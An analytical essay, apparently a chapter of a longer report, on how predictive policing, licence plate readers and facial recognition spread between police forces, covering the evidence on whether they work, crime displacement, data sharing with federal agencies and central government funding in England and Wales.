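Several places have adopted and later abandoned predictive policing, with dated evaluations along the way. The best-known American system grew out of work by California academics with the Los Angeles police. It is based on the idea that a burglary, like an earthquake, temporarily raises the risk of another nearby, and it marks the small boxes on the map where the risk is highest that day. Santa Cruz and Los Angeles began trials in 2011, and a company called PredPol sold the system to dozens of other departments.

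*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler et al., 2015) compared the software with human crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. In Los Angeles, the researchers chose at random each day whether patrols got the software's map or an analyst's. The areas marked by the software contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as those marked by the analysts. At average patrol times, crime fell by 7.4% with the software's maps and by no detectable amount with the analysts' maps. The design is good, but some of the researchers had founded PredPol, and departments had been buying the product for several years before the paper was published.

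Evaluators with less of a stake in predictive policing found weaker evidence that it worked. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood of the RAND Corporation (2014) evaluated a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no significant drop in property crime, though the trial was small and commanders did not follow the plan closely. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021) found 31% less property crime than expected where marked cars patrolled the predicted boxes, but the boxes held so few crimes that the difference could have been chance. Unmarked cars made no difference.

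Chicago ranked people instead of places, and listed those thought most likely to be involved in a shooting. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) studied the 426 people on an early version of the list. Being on the list did not change their chance of becoming a victim but made them more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

In Europe, the idea of predictive policing spread faster than any one product. Zurich's police began testing PRECOBS, a German program based on the observation that professional burglars often return to the same area within days. Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg tried the same program, while North Rhine-Westphalia, Hesse and Berlin developed their own. The German states had their own reason to act, unrelated to Zurich, because burglaries of German homes were rising and reached about 167,000 in 2015. By 2018 they had fallen below 100,000, so almost any tool a police force bought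 at the peak would have appeared to work.

| Place | First use | Evaluation | Finding | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 2011 | 2015 | 7.4% less crime | Ended in 2020 |
| Chicago | 2013 | 2016 | No fewer shooting victims, more arrests | Expanded, then ended in 2019 |
| Baden-Württemberg | 2015 | 2017 | Moderate effect at best | Ended in 2019 |
| Netherlands | 2014, in Amsterdam | 2017 | No clear fall in burglary | National use from 2017 |

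The Dutch case differs from the rest because the country has had a single national police force since 2013. The force extended Amsterdam's system to other towns through an internal decision, without having to persuade their councils.

No place in this record clearly started or stopped because of a published evaluation. Chicago continued for three years after the RAND study and eventually scored nearly 400,000 people. Los Angeles, which produced the only clearly favourable result, stopped using the software in April 2020 after years of protest and a critical review by the police department's inspector general. Its police chief gave the cost during the pandemic as the reason. Kent had stopped in 2018, when its police said that the predictions were good but that they could not easily show any reduction in crime. Santa Cruz, which had already stopped using the system, banned it in 2020.

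One of the most damaging findings about predictive policing came after the contest over it had ended. Reporters at The Markup (2023) checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol's software made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 and found that fewer than 1 in 200 matched a reported crime. When they published this, the company, renamed Geolitica, was already winding down.

The table includes only places that somebody evaluated, and those are unusual. Departments that were never evaluated had even less to teach their neighbours. The practice continued elsewhere after the early adopters gave it up. In 2025, seven years after Kent stopped, Amnesty International reported that 32 British forces had used software to forecast where crime would happen. The British government announced the same year that it wanted an AI crime map of England and Wales by 2030.

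### Do plate readers work?

Most large American police agencies adopted licence plate readers in what the National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* calls a "relatively low information environment". Lum, Koper and colleagues (2019), in *The Rapid Diffusion of License Plate Readers in US Law Enforcement Agencies*, surveyed agencies with 100 or more officers and found that at least two-thirds used the readers, after use had more than tripled in ten years. They thought that public funding, advocacy by police leaders and the intuitive appeal of the devices had probably driven the spread. They also found that agencies seldom tracked how officers used the readers, so a chief who asked a neighbouring department whether they worked would often have heard an impression not backed by data.

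The results of two randomised trials were available by 2012, when many of these agencies had not yet bought licence plate readers. In northern Virginia, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 small areas with a lot of car theft for patrols by cars fitted with readers. Over the next 30 days, neither car theft nor crime generally differed significantly between the two groups of areas. In Mesa, Arizona, another team studied 117 stretches of road that thieves often used. A specialist unit patrolled 45 of them with readers and another 45 while checking plates by hand. Thefts did not differ significantly over the next two weeks. Based on these trials, the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions database rates the technology "Ineffective" for crime prevention.

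Departments that bought readers anyway were not necessarily ignoring the evidence. The Virginia trial involved four officers, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. In Mesa, the readers led to more arrests and recovered cars. Police also want the readers for investigations, and a count of thefts does not measure how useful they are for that. Both trials tested readers on patrol cars, whereas Flock's cameras stand beside the road and record everything that passes.

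Studies of fixed cameras have been less rigorous. Koper and Lum (2019), in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, examined a large network in Charlotte, North Carolina. According to *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, police solved more car thefts and robberies in areas with the most cameras, but the gain was no longer distinguishable from chance once the researchers allowed for differences between cases. In Atlantic City, New Jersey, Shjarback and Sarkos (2025) found fewer shootings and car thefts after the network was expanded, but the city had launched another crime programme in the same month.

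The first large national study appeared in August 2026, when Flock's cameras were already in more than 6,000 communities. Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, obtained from Flock the month when each of 216 agencies switched on its first camera between 2017 and 2023, and matched the dates to crime reports held by the FBI. They compared theft in those places with theft in places of similar size that had no cameras or had not yet installed them. Writing about their working paper in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, they reported that car theft fell by about 11% relative to the comparison group in the first year. Arrests for car theft rose by about 16%. The cameras did not detectably speed up the return of stolen cars overall, although the cars that police recovered came back about six hours sooner.

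The comparison works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without cameras. West (2026), in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft*, argues that their trends already differed. West works for the Institute for Justice, which is suing over the cameras, but the evidence comes from the working paper's own tables. Car thefts in the camera group were falling relative to the others in each of the four months before the cameras went live. Arrests also began rising three months before the cameras went live, which Mourtgos and Adams themselves say prevents them from attributing the rise to the cameras with any precision. Only 168 of the 216 agencies have data from both before and after. The size of the comparison group is also unclear, since West and the Reason Foundation give 3,108 agencies and City Journal gives 1,800.

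Police forces tend to buy cameras when car theft is bad, and theft usually falls after a town's worst year. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026), the company's summary of the research, stresses that theft fell most in the communities where it had been highest. Cameras may help most in those places, or theft there may have fallen furthest because it had risen so high. Flock, which supplied the data but did not pay for the study, mentions the early rise in arrests but not the early fall in thefts.

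Mourtgos and Adams's second estimate is more persuasive because it uses the ratio of car theft to other property crime, which had moved similarly in both groups beforehand. That ratio fell by 5.2%. If car theft fell by 11%, other property crime must have fallen by roughly 6% in the same places. This is rough arithmetic on two separate models, but it suggests that about half of the headline effect came from something broader than the cameras. An effect of around 5% would still be useful, but it would be too small for one town to notice in its own figures, so neighbours who compared results informally would learn nothing reliable from each other.

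Even a perfect estimate of the technology's effect in one place might not hold in another. Lum, Koper and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing*, conclude from many impact tests that results depend heavily on how a department uses the technology. In most cities, the dispute is about the technology's harms. Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge that their study does not measure the harm when an officer looks up a former partner, and Henrico County dropped its cameras about six weeks after the study came out, for reasons unrelated to car theft.

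### Copied wording

Comparing governments' documents can show who copied, while adoption dates show only who went first. Long runs of identical words in two governments' documents are unlikely to be a coincidence. To find them, researchers split each document into overlapping sequences of, for example, ten words and count how many also appear in the other. To catch light rewording, they convert each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and look for sentences in the two documents whose lists nearly match.

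Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, applied both methods to the advice on AI that 35 states and Puerto Rico had issued to schools. They compared each document with model guidance from TeachAI, an initiative that the non-profit Code.org helped launch. Wyoming had used TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah had adapted it. Across all the documents, they found 6,239 matching ten-word sequences and 88 nearly identical sentences. The sequences overlap, which inflates the first figure, since a single copied sentence of 30 words produces 21 of them.

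Direct borrowing between states was rarer. Memon and colleagues found 61 cases of one state citing another, and most of these citations were to a few early publishers such as Oregon, Washington and North Carolina. Only eight took something specific, as when Wisconsin presented material "borrowed from" Washington. (Memon helped to write Washington's guidance.) States in the same region cited sources no more similar than those cited by states far apart, and the topics that states covered were almost unrelated to party or to most characteristics of their populations.

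This is an example of Galton's problem. Wyoming and Utah share wording because both took it from TeachAI, but a researcher who compared only the two states would conclude that one had copied the other. To avoid this error, the researcher can remove the template's text first and see what overlap remains. The same caution applies to legislation. Kim's *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* compared more than 600 AI bills from state legislatures between 2017 and 2025 and found that similar wording often came from legislators reintroducing their own bills or filing duplicates to send a signal. Reuse across both states and sessions was limited.

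Shared wording doesn't show why an official used a template. They may have compared it carefully with the alternatives or simply needed to meet a deadline. School guidance is also easier to study than police technology because education departments publish it in full. A similar comparison of police departments' written rules on plate readers would be an inexpensive way to find out whether departments borrow from their neighbours, the state or the supplier.

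### Why bad policies spread and good ones don't

Governments do not learn only from results, so bad policies can spread and good ones can fail to. *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)* (2021), a later book by Shipan and Volden, argues that how widely a policy has spread is a poor guide to its merit. Their smoking study had already shown both problems. Small cities copied bigger neighbours whether or not the policy suited them, and cities held back from laws that turned out well because the towns around them had not yet acted.

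American police have their own precedent in D.A.R.E., a programme in which officers teach schoolchildren to refuse drugs. It began in Los Angeles in 1983 and at its height reached about three-quarters of the country's school districts. Ennett and colleagues (1994) pooled evaluations of the programme and found very little effect on drug use. Schools kept it for years afterwards. It was visible, parents and police liked it, and no district could tell from its own pupils that it wasn't working.

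Plate readers share most of those features. When a camera finds an abducted child, it makes the news the same day, while detecting a 5% change in car theft takes a study of 216 agencies. Misuse is even harder to detect. For decades, police who use the FBI's databases have had to accept outside audits or risk losing access. Mourtgos and Adams point out that no equivalent exists for plate readers, although outside audits have often uncovered abuse. In 2020 California's state auditor examined four agencies that used the readers and found that none had ever audited any searches.

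## Displaced crime and shared data: how one system changes its neighbours' choices

One town's plate readers can change how useful the same cameras would be to the next town, even if that town's council ignores the research on them and has no wish to resemble anyone. The cameras may push crime over the boundary or deter it on both sides, and they produce records that other police forces can search. Both are spillovers, meaning effects of one jurisdiction's choice on another. The towns in Shipan and Volden's study held back from smoking laws because they feared losing diners to the town next door. With plate readers, the same pressure can push towns towards adoption, because every town would like car thieves to go elsewhere.

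### Two towns with invented numbers

Suppose two neighbouring towns, East and West, each have 100 car thefts a year. All the numbers here are invented. A town gains one point for each prevented theft and loses 15 points a year if it has a camera system, counting both the contract and the privacy that residents lose.

Suppose that East and West are neighbouring towns and that cameras displace thieves. If only East has cameras, it has 20 fewer thefts, but 12 of those happen in West instead. If both towns have cameras, thieves have no easier town within reach and some give up, so each town has 20 fewer thefts.

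Now suppose cameras deter thieves across the whole area, perhaps because the same few people steal in both towns and an arrest in one stops them in the other. If only East has cameras, thefts fall by 20 there and by 12 in West. If both have them, thefts fall by 25 in each, since the second system mostly catches people the first would have caught anyway.

| Who has cameras | If cameras displace thieves: East, West | If cameras deter thieves everywhere: East, West |
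|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| East only | +5, −12 | +5, +12 |
| Both | +5, +5 | +10, +10 |

If cameras displace crime, they are worth 5 points to West when East has none and 17 points when East has them, since West then goes from −12 to +5. If cameras deter crime across the whole area, West would gain 5 points by buying first but lose 2 by buying second, so it lets East pay, which economists call free-riding. This leaves the area 3 points worse off, because two systems are worth 20 points in total and one is worth 17.

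Displacement can also leave both towns with cameras that neither should have bought. If the price rises to 25 points, preventing 20 thefts no longer justifies it, so neither town wants to buy first. But if East buys anyway, perhaps because its council overestimates the effect, West loses 5 points if it also buys and 12 if it doesn't, so it does better to buy. Both towns are then worse off than if neither had cameras, but a town that gave them up alone would lose another 7 points.

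These results depend on what displaced thieves do when they find cameras in West too. If they steal there anyway, each town has 92 thefts when both have cameras. At the original price, West then gains 5 points from buying whether or not East has bought, so East's cameras hurt West without giving it a new reason to buy its own.

### Three cities and a vote

Batabyal, Kourtit and Nijkamp (2020), in *A Political-Economy Analysis of the Provision of Urban Anti-Crime Technologies*, use a model of this last kind, in which a neighbour's system helps or harms a city by a fixed amount whatever the city itself does. Their example is facial recognition in three cities, such as Buffalo, Rochester and Syracuse in New York State. The well-being of a resident of city 1 is

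u₁ = 1 − c₁t₁ + b₁t₁ + s₁₂t₂ + s₁₃t₃

The 1 at the start is the resident's income. Each t is 1 if that city gives its police the technology and 0 if not. Residents pay the cost c₁ through taxes and receive the benefit b₁. The spillover s₁₂ is the effect on city 1 when city 2 adopts the technology. It is positive if, say, people from city 1 feel safer when they visit city 2, and negative if offenders move from city 2 to city 1.

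If you add up the well-being of all three cities, city 1 should adopt when

b₁ − c₁ + s₂₁ + s₃₁ > 0

The last two terms are the effects of the city's choice on the other two cities. A city that decides for itself ignores them and adopts when b₁ − c₁ > 0. It may therefore adopt when it shouldn't if its cameras push crime into neighbouring cities, or fail to adopt when it should if they also protect those cities. Batabyal and colleagues conclude that separate decisions are efficient only if the spillovers cancel out, but a yes-or-no choice can be efficient even when they don't. For example, if a city's own net benefit is 10 and the harm to its neighbours is 2, it should adopt even after counting that harm.

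Handing the decision to a higher authority doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the three cities share every cost equally and vote on each city's system. Each system gives the other two cities the same positive spillover s. Another city will vote for city 1's system if s is more than its share of the cost, c₁/3. But the system is worth having for the three cities together if b₁ + 2s is more than c₁. The two tests agree whatever the system costs only if s equals b₁.

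A majority vote can reject a system that is worth its cost or approve one that isn't, as an invented example shows. Suppose three cities split a system's cost of 9 equally, so each pays 3. If the host city would gain 6 and the others 2 each, the other two vote it down, although the total benefit of 10 exceeds the cost. If the host would gain only 2 and the others 3.2 each, the other two approve it, although the total benefit is only 8.4. The second mistake can happen only when the neighbours outvote the host, which in this example would rather not have the system.

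Batabyal and colleagues list five reasons why facial recognition is contentious: privacy, discrimination, misuse, errors and due process. None of them has its own term in the model, where the cost is a sum of money and everyone in a city has the same interests. The model also can't be used to explain why one city's adoption would prompt another's, since a city's own test, b₁ − c₁ > 0, includes nothing about its neighbours. Batabyal and colleagues leave a game between cities, like the one between East and West, for later work, and they leave open the size and direction of the spillovers.

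### How much crime moves

The best measurements come from studies of cameras and tracking devices other than plate readers. *The Effects of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Priks, 2015) studied the Stockholm subway, which installed its first station cameras in 2006 and had them in every station by the end of 2008. The transport authority installed them to make passengers feel safer, not in response to rising crime, so stations still waiting for cameras were a fair comparison for those that already had them.

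Crime fell by about 25% at stations in the city centre, or almost three crimes a month at a typical one. The cameras reduced crimes that people plan, with robbery down 60% and pickpocketing down 20%, but assaults and drug offences did not change. Suburban stations saw no effect. Using records of crime just outside the station entrances, Priks estimated that of about 575 crimes the cameras prevented in stations each year, 75 happened nearby instead. Most of the benefit was therefore real, though the records did not cover crime that moved farther away.

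Other studies disagree about displacement. Some of those reviewed in *Surveillance cameras and crime* found that crime rose in adjacent areas, some found no change, and some found that it fell there too. Economists writing on VoxEU, a site for summaries of economic research, found no significant evidence of displacement from cameras that police monitored.

Car theft may move elsewhere more easily than pickpocketing. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied Lojack, a hidden radio device that lets police find a stolen car. From 2001 Ford installed it in certain new models in four Mexican states and advertised this heavily, so thieves knew which models had it and where. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, from 247 a year to 128. Thefts of the same models in the other states rose by 52%, or about 22 cars a year, equal to 18% of the reduction.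 The theft risk rose by 156% in the nearest third of those states, whose capitals lay within 320 kilometres of a protected state's capital. Gonzalez-Navarro found no statistically significant increase farther away.

He found no clear change for models that never had Lojack, in either group of states. He infers that thieves were supplying a market for parts of particular models and went where they could still steal those models. The increase is based on a small number of cars, since thieves had been stealing only 42 cars of those models a year in the unprotected states. Still, Gonzalez-Navarro concludes, as in the first version of the two-town game, that introducing such a device in one area increases demand for it next door.

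Lojack had the opposite effect in the United States, where thieves couldn't tell which cars carried it and so had to worry about all of them. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* links the device to a sharp fall in car theft in central cities and a smaller one in the rest of the state. The two cases suggest that displacement depends a good deal on whether offenders can see where the protection ends.

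Flock's plate readers stand on poles beside the road, so thieves can learn which towns have them and may steal cars elsewhere. But police also use the readers to find cars stolen in other towns, because a thief who takes a car in a town without readers may drive it past one in the next town. There seems to be no published estimate of how much crime fixed plate readers displace, so nobody knows which effect is larger.

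A rough calculation suggests that displacement alone would seldom change a council's mind. Suppose cameras cut car theft by 5%, about what remained of Mourtgos and Adams's estimate after allowing for the wider fall in property crime, and 18% of the prevented thefts move elsewhere, as in Mexico. A town with 200 car thefts a year would have ten fewer, and about two of those would move to its neighbours, too few for them to notice. A council might still buy cameras because it believes thieves are coming from next door, and a police chief or salesman can make that case without any data.

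Displacement also makes it harder to measure whether cameras work. If thieves move from towns with cameras to the towns that researchers use for comparison, the difference in theft between the two groups overstates the benefit. If the cameras also deter theft in the comparison towns, the difference understates it. For this reason, Gonzalez-Navarro compared each group of cars with its own past instead of making the usual comparison between places. The problem is probably small in the national Flock study, because most of its comparison towns need not be near a town with new cameras.

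### How a search reaches another town's cameras

Shared data affects a neighbour even if no crime is displaced. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, 2025) uses Flock's documents and police search logs to piece together how the company's data sharing works.

1. When a car passes a camera, Flock stores the plate in a central database, together with the make, the colour and details such as a roof rack or a broken window.
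2. Each customer's cameras form a network, and the customer chooses who else may search it. The options run from nobody, through named agencies, agencies within a certain distance and agencies in the same state, to a nationwide setting.
3. An officer somewhere else types in a plate or a description, a period of time and a reason for the search.
4. The software runs the search on every network open to that officer's agency and returns the sightings from all of them.
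5. Flock keeps a log of the search for the agency that made it and another for each agency whose cameras it covered. The logs give the officer's agency, the reason and the number of networks, but not what the search found.

Nobody in the town that owns the cameras has to approve the search, and the town may not know about it unless somebody later reads the log. Shops and residents' associations can also join and pass their own cameras' records to the police automatically, though Flock says they can't search police data. In Yakima, Washington, the police department's sharing settings gave it access to the cameras at 92 branches of Lowe's, a chain of hardware stores, some of them in other states.

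Each member of a camera-sharing network gains more as others join. If ten towns with 20 cameras each share everything, each pays for 20 cameras and can search 200. An eleventh town that pays for 20 can search 220, and adds 20 to what each of the others can search. Flock Safety's own survey gives some idea of how much police use this sharing. The company says that more than three in four of its customer agencies help a neighbouring department at least once a month, and one in five do so daily.

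The same arithmetic works in reverse when a member leaves. The four jurisdictions around Richmond had 320 Flock cameras between them. Assuming all four shared with one another, the departures of Goochland and Henrico cut the number that Richmond and Chesterfield could search to 187. Richmond was paying for the same 99 cameras but could search 133 fewer in the area where its suspects were most likely to drive. This is what Mayor Avula meant when he spoke of how regional partners affect the technology's usefulness. If Richmond leaves too, Chesterfield will have only its own 88 cameras to search.

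Nearby members are more useful than distant ones, however, because a camera two miles away may find a car stolen this morning, while one two thousand miles away almost never will. The risk of misuse does not fall with distance, since an officer anywhere can run an improper search. Suppose, for illustration, that each agency with access has a one in a thousand chance each year of misusing a given town's data. If the town shares with 90 agencies, the chance that at least one misuses it is about 9% a year. If it shares with 6,500, the chance is above 99%. Since most of the benefit comes from neighbours but most of the risk comes from everyone else, there is a good argument for a small regional network over a national one.

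When a town refuses cameras, its residents are still recorded whenever they drive through a town that has them, so refusal protects their privacy less with every neighbour that signs up. The council might then see refusing as pointless, even though it has not been persuaded that the cameras work. Or it may decide to lobby its neighbours or the state as well as voting on its own contract.

### The size of the network

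Young Americans for Liberty, which campaigns against Flock's cameras, says the company told the Washington Post in August 2026 that it had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, recording about 20 billion plate scans a month. That is roughly 5,500 scans a day per camera. In October 2025, the Center for Human Rights put the number of cameras at more than 80,000. Fortune reports fewer communities, more than 5,000 in 49 states. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says 7,000 of the country's more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies are Flock customers.

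None of these numbers measures how many cameras a particular officer can search. The sharing report for the police department in Renton, Washington, listed 91 organisations that shared their networks with it, but the department's search log recorded searches across as many as 6,511 networks. The Center for Human Rights found similar gaps at all but two of the agencies it could check. One explanation is that the sharing reports list only partners that agencies approved individually, and omit those added through the nationwide setting. Outsiders can't confirm this because Flock's logs don't name the networks an agency searched.

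### Federal access to Washington's cameras

Washington State's Keep Washington Working law bars police from spending local resources on civil immigration enforcement. In July 2025 the Center for Human Rights began asking 48 agencies that used Flock cameras for their sharing settings and search logs, to find out whether federal immigration agencies could search the camera data. More than 30 of the 48 supplied at least some records. The center found three routes, which it called the front, back and side doors.

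The US Border Patrol had "front door" access when an agency approved it as a direct sharing partner, and "back door" access when it could use an agency's cameras without that approval. The table includes the agencies that released logs and the two that had approved direct sharing but did not release theirs.

| Agency's position on sharing with Border Patrol | Agencies | Agencies whose logs show Border Patrol searches |
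|---|---|---|
| Had approved it directly | 8 | 6 (the other two released no logs) |
| Had not approved it | 15 | 10 |
| Sharing settings not released | 1 | 1 |

Border Patrol searched the cameras of 17 of the 22 agencies whose logs researchers obtained, and 10 of those 17 had never explicitly agreed to it. The searches ran from at least May to August 2025. Officers gave reasons that included "immigration", money laundering, drug trafficking and vague terms such as "investigation", so the number of searches is not a count of immigration cases.

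It is still unclear how the ten came to be open. In August 2025, after reporters in Colorado found similar searches there, Flock disclosed a pilot programme with the border agency, which had no contract with the company. The news site 404 Media concluded that the programme had in effect opened the whole national network. Alternatively, local departments may have turned on nationwide sharing by ticking one box, without realising that it included federal agencies. The records did not show who had ticked it. Renton and the police in Prosser listed no partners outside Washington, yet Border Patrol searched the data of both. Flock has since put federal agencies in a separate category that is excluded from statewide and nationwide sharing.

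That change does not prevent "side door" searches, which a local officer runs as a favour to a federal agent. On 23 May 2025 someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office made two searches across 89 networks and entered "ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency, as the reason. The searches appeared in the logs of at least ten other Washington agencies. Police in other states ran thousands of searches that reached Washington cameras, with reasons such as "ICE" or "criminal alien". The researchers could identify these searches only because officers gave the real reason, so the true number is probably higher.

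Police can also use data from a state with different laws on matters other than immigration. In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, where almost all abortions are illegal, searched for a woman, giving the reason that she had had an abortion. The search covered plate readers in Prosser and Yakima, Washington, where state law protects access to abortion. The two towns' voters had no say over the Texas officer, and Washington's legislature had not yet passed any law on plate readers.

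Only three agencies' logs showed neither Border Patrol searches nor searches on behalf of immigration agencies: the Kittitas County sheriff and the police in Mount Vernon and Olympia. The researchers attribute this to the three having limited access to agencies in Washington. That fits Mount Vernon and Olympia, but the researchers' own appendix lists out-of-state partners for Kittitas, and they had only one month of its logs. Limiting access to in-state agencies probably helps, but a list of in-state partners did not prevent such searches in Renton and Prosser.

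The findings come from one state and from agencies that agreed to release records. Five cities refused to release their logs of outside searches, arguing that the logs were not public records because their own staff had never looked at them. Without looking at the logs, those cities were unlikely to have caught a problem.

### Using a system without adopting it

Police can get around bans on facial recognition too. An officer whose city forbids the software need only email a photograph to a force that has it. These searches compare a still image against a database, rather than matching faces live in the street.

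Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* summarises a May 2024 Washington Post investigation into two cities with such bans. San Francisco banned the software in 2019, but its police asked a regional intelligence centre and the police in neighbouring Daly City for at least five searches, none of which produced a successful match. Police in Austin, Texas, made 13 requests to a neighbouring department, and some led to arrests.

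Officers in Austin sent search requests to an officer in Leander, a suburb half an hour's drive to the north, who ran them and usually emailed back the results. Leander had an account with Clearview AI, which built its database from photographs on the public internet. Austin's rules already covered this, since they barred staff from using "information obtained" from facial recognition, with some exceptions. The arrangement did not involve sharing an account, which Clearview forbids. The city council said it had not known about the complaint. San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, described the general problem: "Police are using it but not saying they are using it."

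Eighteen known requests are very few for two large cities, so the bans may have prevented nearly all the searches that their police would otherwise have made. However, the count includes only requests that left a record. The requests do show that a neighbour's adoption can partly undo a government's refusal without any decision by that government.

A count of adopters misses all of this. It would list Leander as a user of facial recognition and Austin as a place that had rejected it, although both police forces used the results. The same happens with plate readers. Two of the Flock users in the Washington records, the Kitsap County sheriff and the Monroe police, had no Flock cameras. Border Patrol had no contract with Flock in 2025 and would not have appeared on a customer list, yet it was searching thousands of networks at a time.

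Shared access can also distort the results of event history models. If Austin can borrow Leander's system, it has less reason to buy one, so a model might find that a neighbour's adoption reduces the chance that a city adopts, even as use of the capability spreads. Similarly, a cancellation can look like the end of use when the police still ask the next town for searches. It would be better to record separately whether a jurisdiction owns a system, whether its officers can search one, and how many searches they make or request. Flock's logs already hold much of this information for plate readers. For facial recognition, a city would have to make its police log every request to another agency.

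### Safeguards

Supporters of plate readers mostly want to keep the network and control who searches it. City Journal's *Police Tech’s PR Problem* argues that strong safeguards are "what allows police to have technology at all". Rankin and Lauer's (2026) Associated Press report, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, describes the safeguards Flock announced in August 2026. By 1 January 2027, every police customer must use a tool that looks for abnormal searches and locks the user out until someone reviews them. Officers must enter a code that ties each search to a case, and the system will flag emergency exceptions for review. The standard retention period drops from 30 days to seven, with longer storage for case evidence. Customers will also be able to choose which offences outside agencies may search their cameras for, and so block searches for immigration enforcement.

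The shorter storage period should do the most to limit what outsiders can see, because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. At 20 billion scans a month, it would cut the records available at any time from about 20 billion to under five billion, excluding those kept as evidence. The tool for abnormal searches should catch cases like one Fortune describes, in which an officer allegedly made more than 700 unauthorised searches for his estranged wife's car in under two years. In Savannah, Georgia, an earlier, voluntary version of the audit function led the police department to fire six employees. The accusations included looking up friends and relatives and letting an officer from another agency use the city's cameras.

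A single search done as a favour is harder to catch, because the offence filter relies on the searching officer to state the offence truthfully, and a valid case code doesn't prove that the search was for that case. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice called the changes "window dressing" because police would still decide who gets searched. He wants judges to make that decision by issuing warrants. Chuck Wexler, who runs a policing think tank, thinks a balance is possible but expects it to come more from departments' own policies than from the company.

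Neither the filter nor the code would have stopped the requests from Austin, because police there wanted help with their own investigations and the officer in Leander was entitled to use the account. Austin already had the rule it needed, but its officers were getting round it, which came to light only through a newspaper with access to their emails.

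## Vendors, grants and central governments: adoption pushed from outside

The officers in Austin and Leander dealt with each other directly. Two governments can also adopt the same system because each dealt with the same third party, such as a company that sold to both, a ministry that paid for both or a court whose ruling bound both. On a map this looks the same as neighbours influencing each other, as does adoption driven by a county-wide run of car thefts. But sales visits, grants, shared contracts and judgments leave dated records, which a researcher can compare with the dates of adoption.

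Money or orders from a higher government count as coercion, one of the four routes. A sales campaign fits none of them, because it can succeed even if no government's choice influences another's. In practice, companies often use one customer to win the next, which makes it hard to distinguish the effect of a sales campaign from the influence of one government on another.

### Live facial recognition in England and Wales

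England and Wales have 43 local police forces. Each chief constable decides how the force operates, but the Home Office, the interior ministry, supplies much of the money. London's Metropolitan Police first tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016. South Wales Police, the national lead on the technology, began using it in 2017 with a Home Office grant, so central government was involved in the spread from the start.

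Parliament had passed no law on police use of facial recognition. Ball (2026) explains in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* that forces relied on their own written policies. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whose face South Wales Police had probably scanned at least twice, took the force to court and won on appeal in 2020. The judges found that its policy was too vague about who could go on a watchlist and where officers could use the cameras, and that the force had not done enough to check for racial or gender bias. But they accepted that a police policy could in principle be a sufficient legal basis. Every other force could therefore see from the ruling what its own policy had to contain, and in 2022 the College of Policing, the national standards body, issued guidance for all forces.

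Few forces took this up until Essex bought its own system in 2024. After riots that summer, Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised wider use of the technology, and in August 2025 the Home Office announced ten camera vans for seven more forces: Bedfordshire, Greater Manchester, Hampshire and the Isle of Wight, Surrey, Sussex, Thames Valley and West Yorkshire. Big Brother Watch's *Unprecedented Expansion of Facial Recognition Is “Worrying for Democracy”* (2025), a statement from a campaign group that opposes the cameras, described the seven as buying the technology. According to Statewatch's *England*, a mid-2026 article by another civil liberties group, the government provided the vans. If Statewatch is right, one central government decision led to all seven adoptions, and modelling them as separate choices would show a strong tendency for forces to adopt together.

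Statewatch counted at least four forces that used live facial recognition for the first time in the first half of 2026: Cambridgeshire, Hampshire, Norfolk and Thames Valley. Only Hampshire and Thames Valley were on the August list. Bedfordshire influenced neighbouring Cambridgeshire, whose police borrowed its van to scan faces in Peterborough town centre, but Bedfordshire was itself one of the seven forces in the government's plan. Five of the six forces in the east of England had used the cameras by then, and Essex had bought its system before the programme began. Someone looking only at dates and a map would probably conclude that the practice had spread outwards from Essex.

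In January 2026 the Home Office said it would pay for 40 more facial recognition vans, for a total of 50, enough for every force in England and Wales to have one. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) instead describes an £11 million investment that will "triple" the number of vans. Both figures can be right if forces already owned about ten others, since the total would then go from 20 to 60. If every force does get a van, neighbouring forces will no longer influence whether a force adopts one, but they could still affect how often it uses the van and on whom.

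Central government made these decisions before much of the evidence was in. The Met published its results from Croydon, south London, in May 2026, four months after the Home Office had announced the extra 40 vans. The Met ran fixed cameras on lampposts there from October 2025 to March 2026, and the Home Office credits them with 173 arrests. It also cites a 10.5% year-on-year fall in crime in Croydon, but gives no comparison area, so the fall may have had other causes. The Met scanned almost half a million faces and reported one false alert. That is about one arrest per 2,900 scans, compared with one per 19,000 in Essex, where police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests. Other forces could learn from that difference.

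Essex Police asked University of Cambridge researchers to test its system, and they sent 188 people past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. The software recognised about half of those on the watchlist and rarely flagged anyone wrongly. But it was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others, and it recognised men more often than women. With such a system, a wanted white man is more likely to pass unnoticed than a wanted Black man. Essex suspended its deployments, and the data protection regulator made the suspension public in March 2026. The force resumed them after working with the supplier and changing its procedures. Officers were using the cameras in Brentwood on 10 May.

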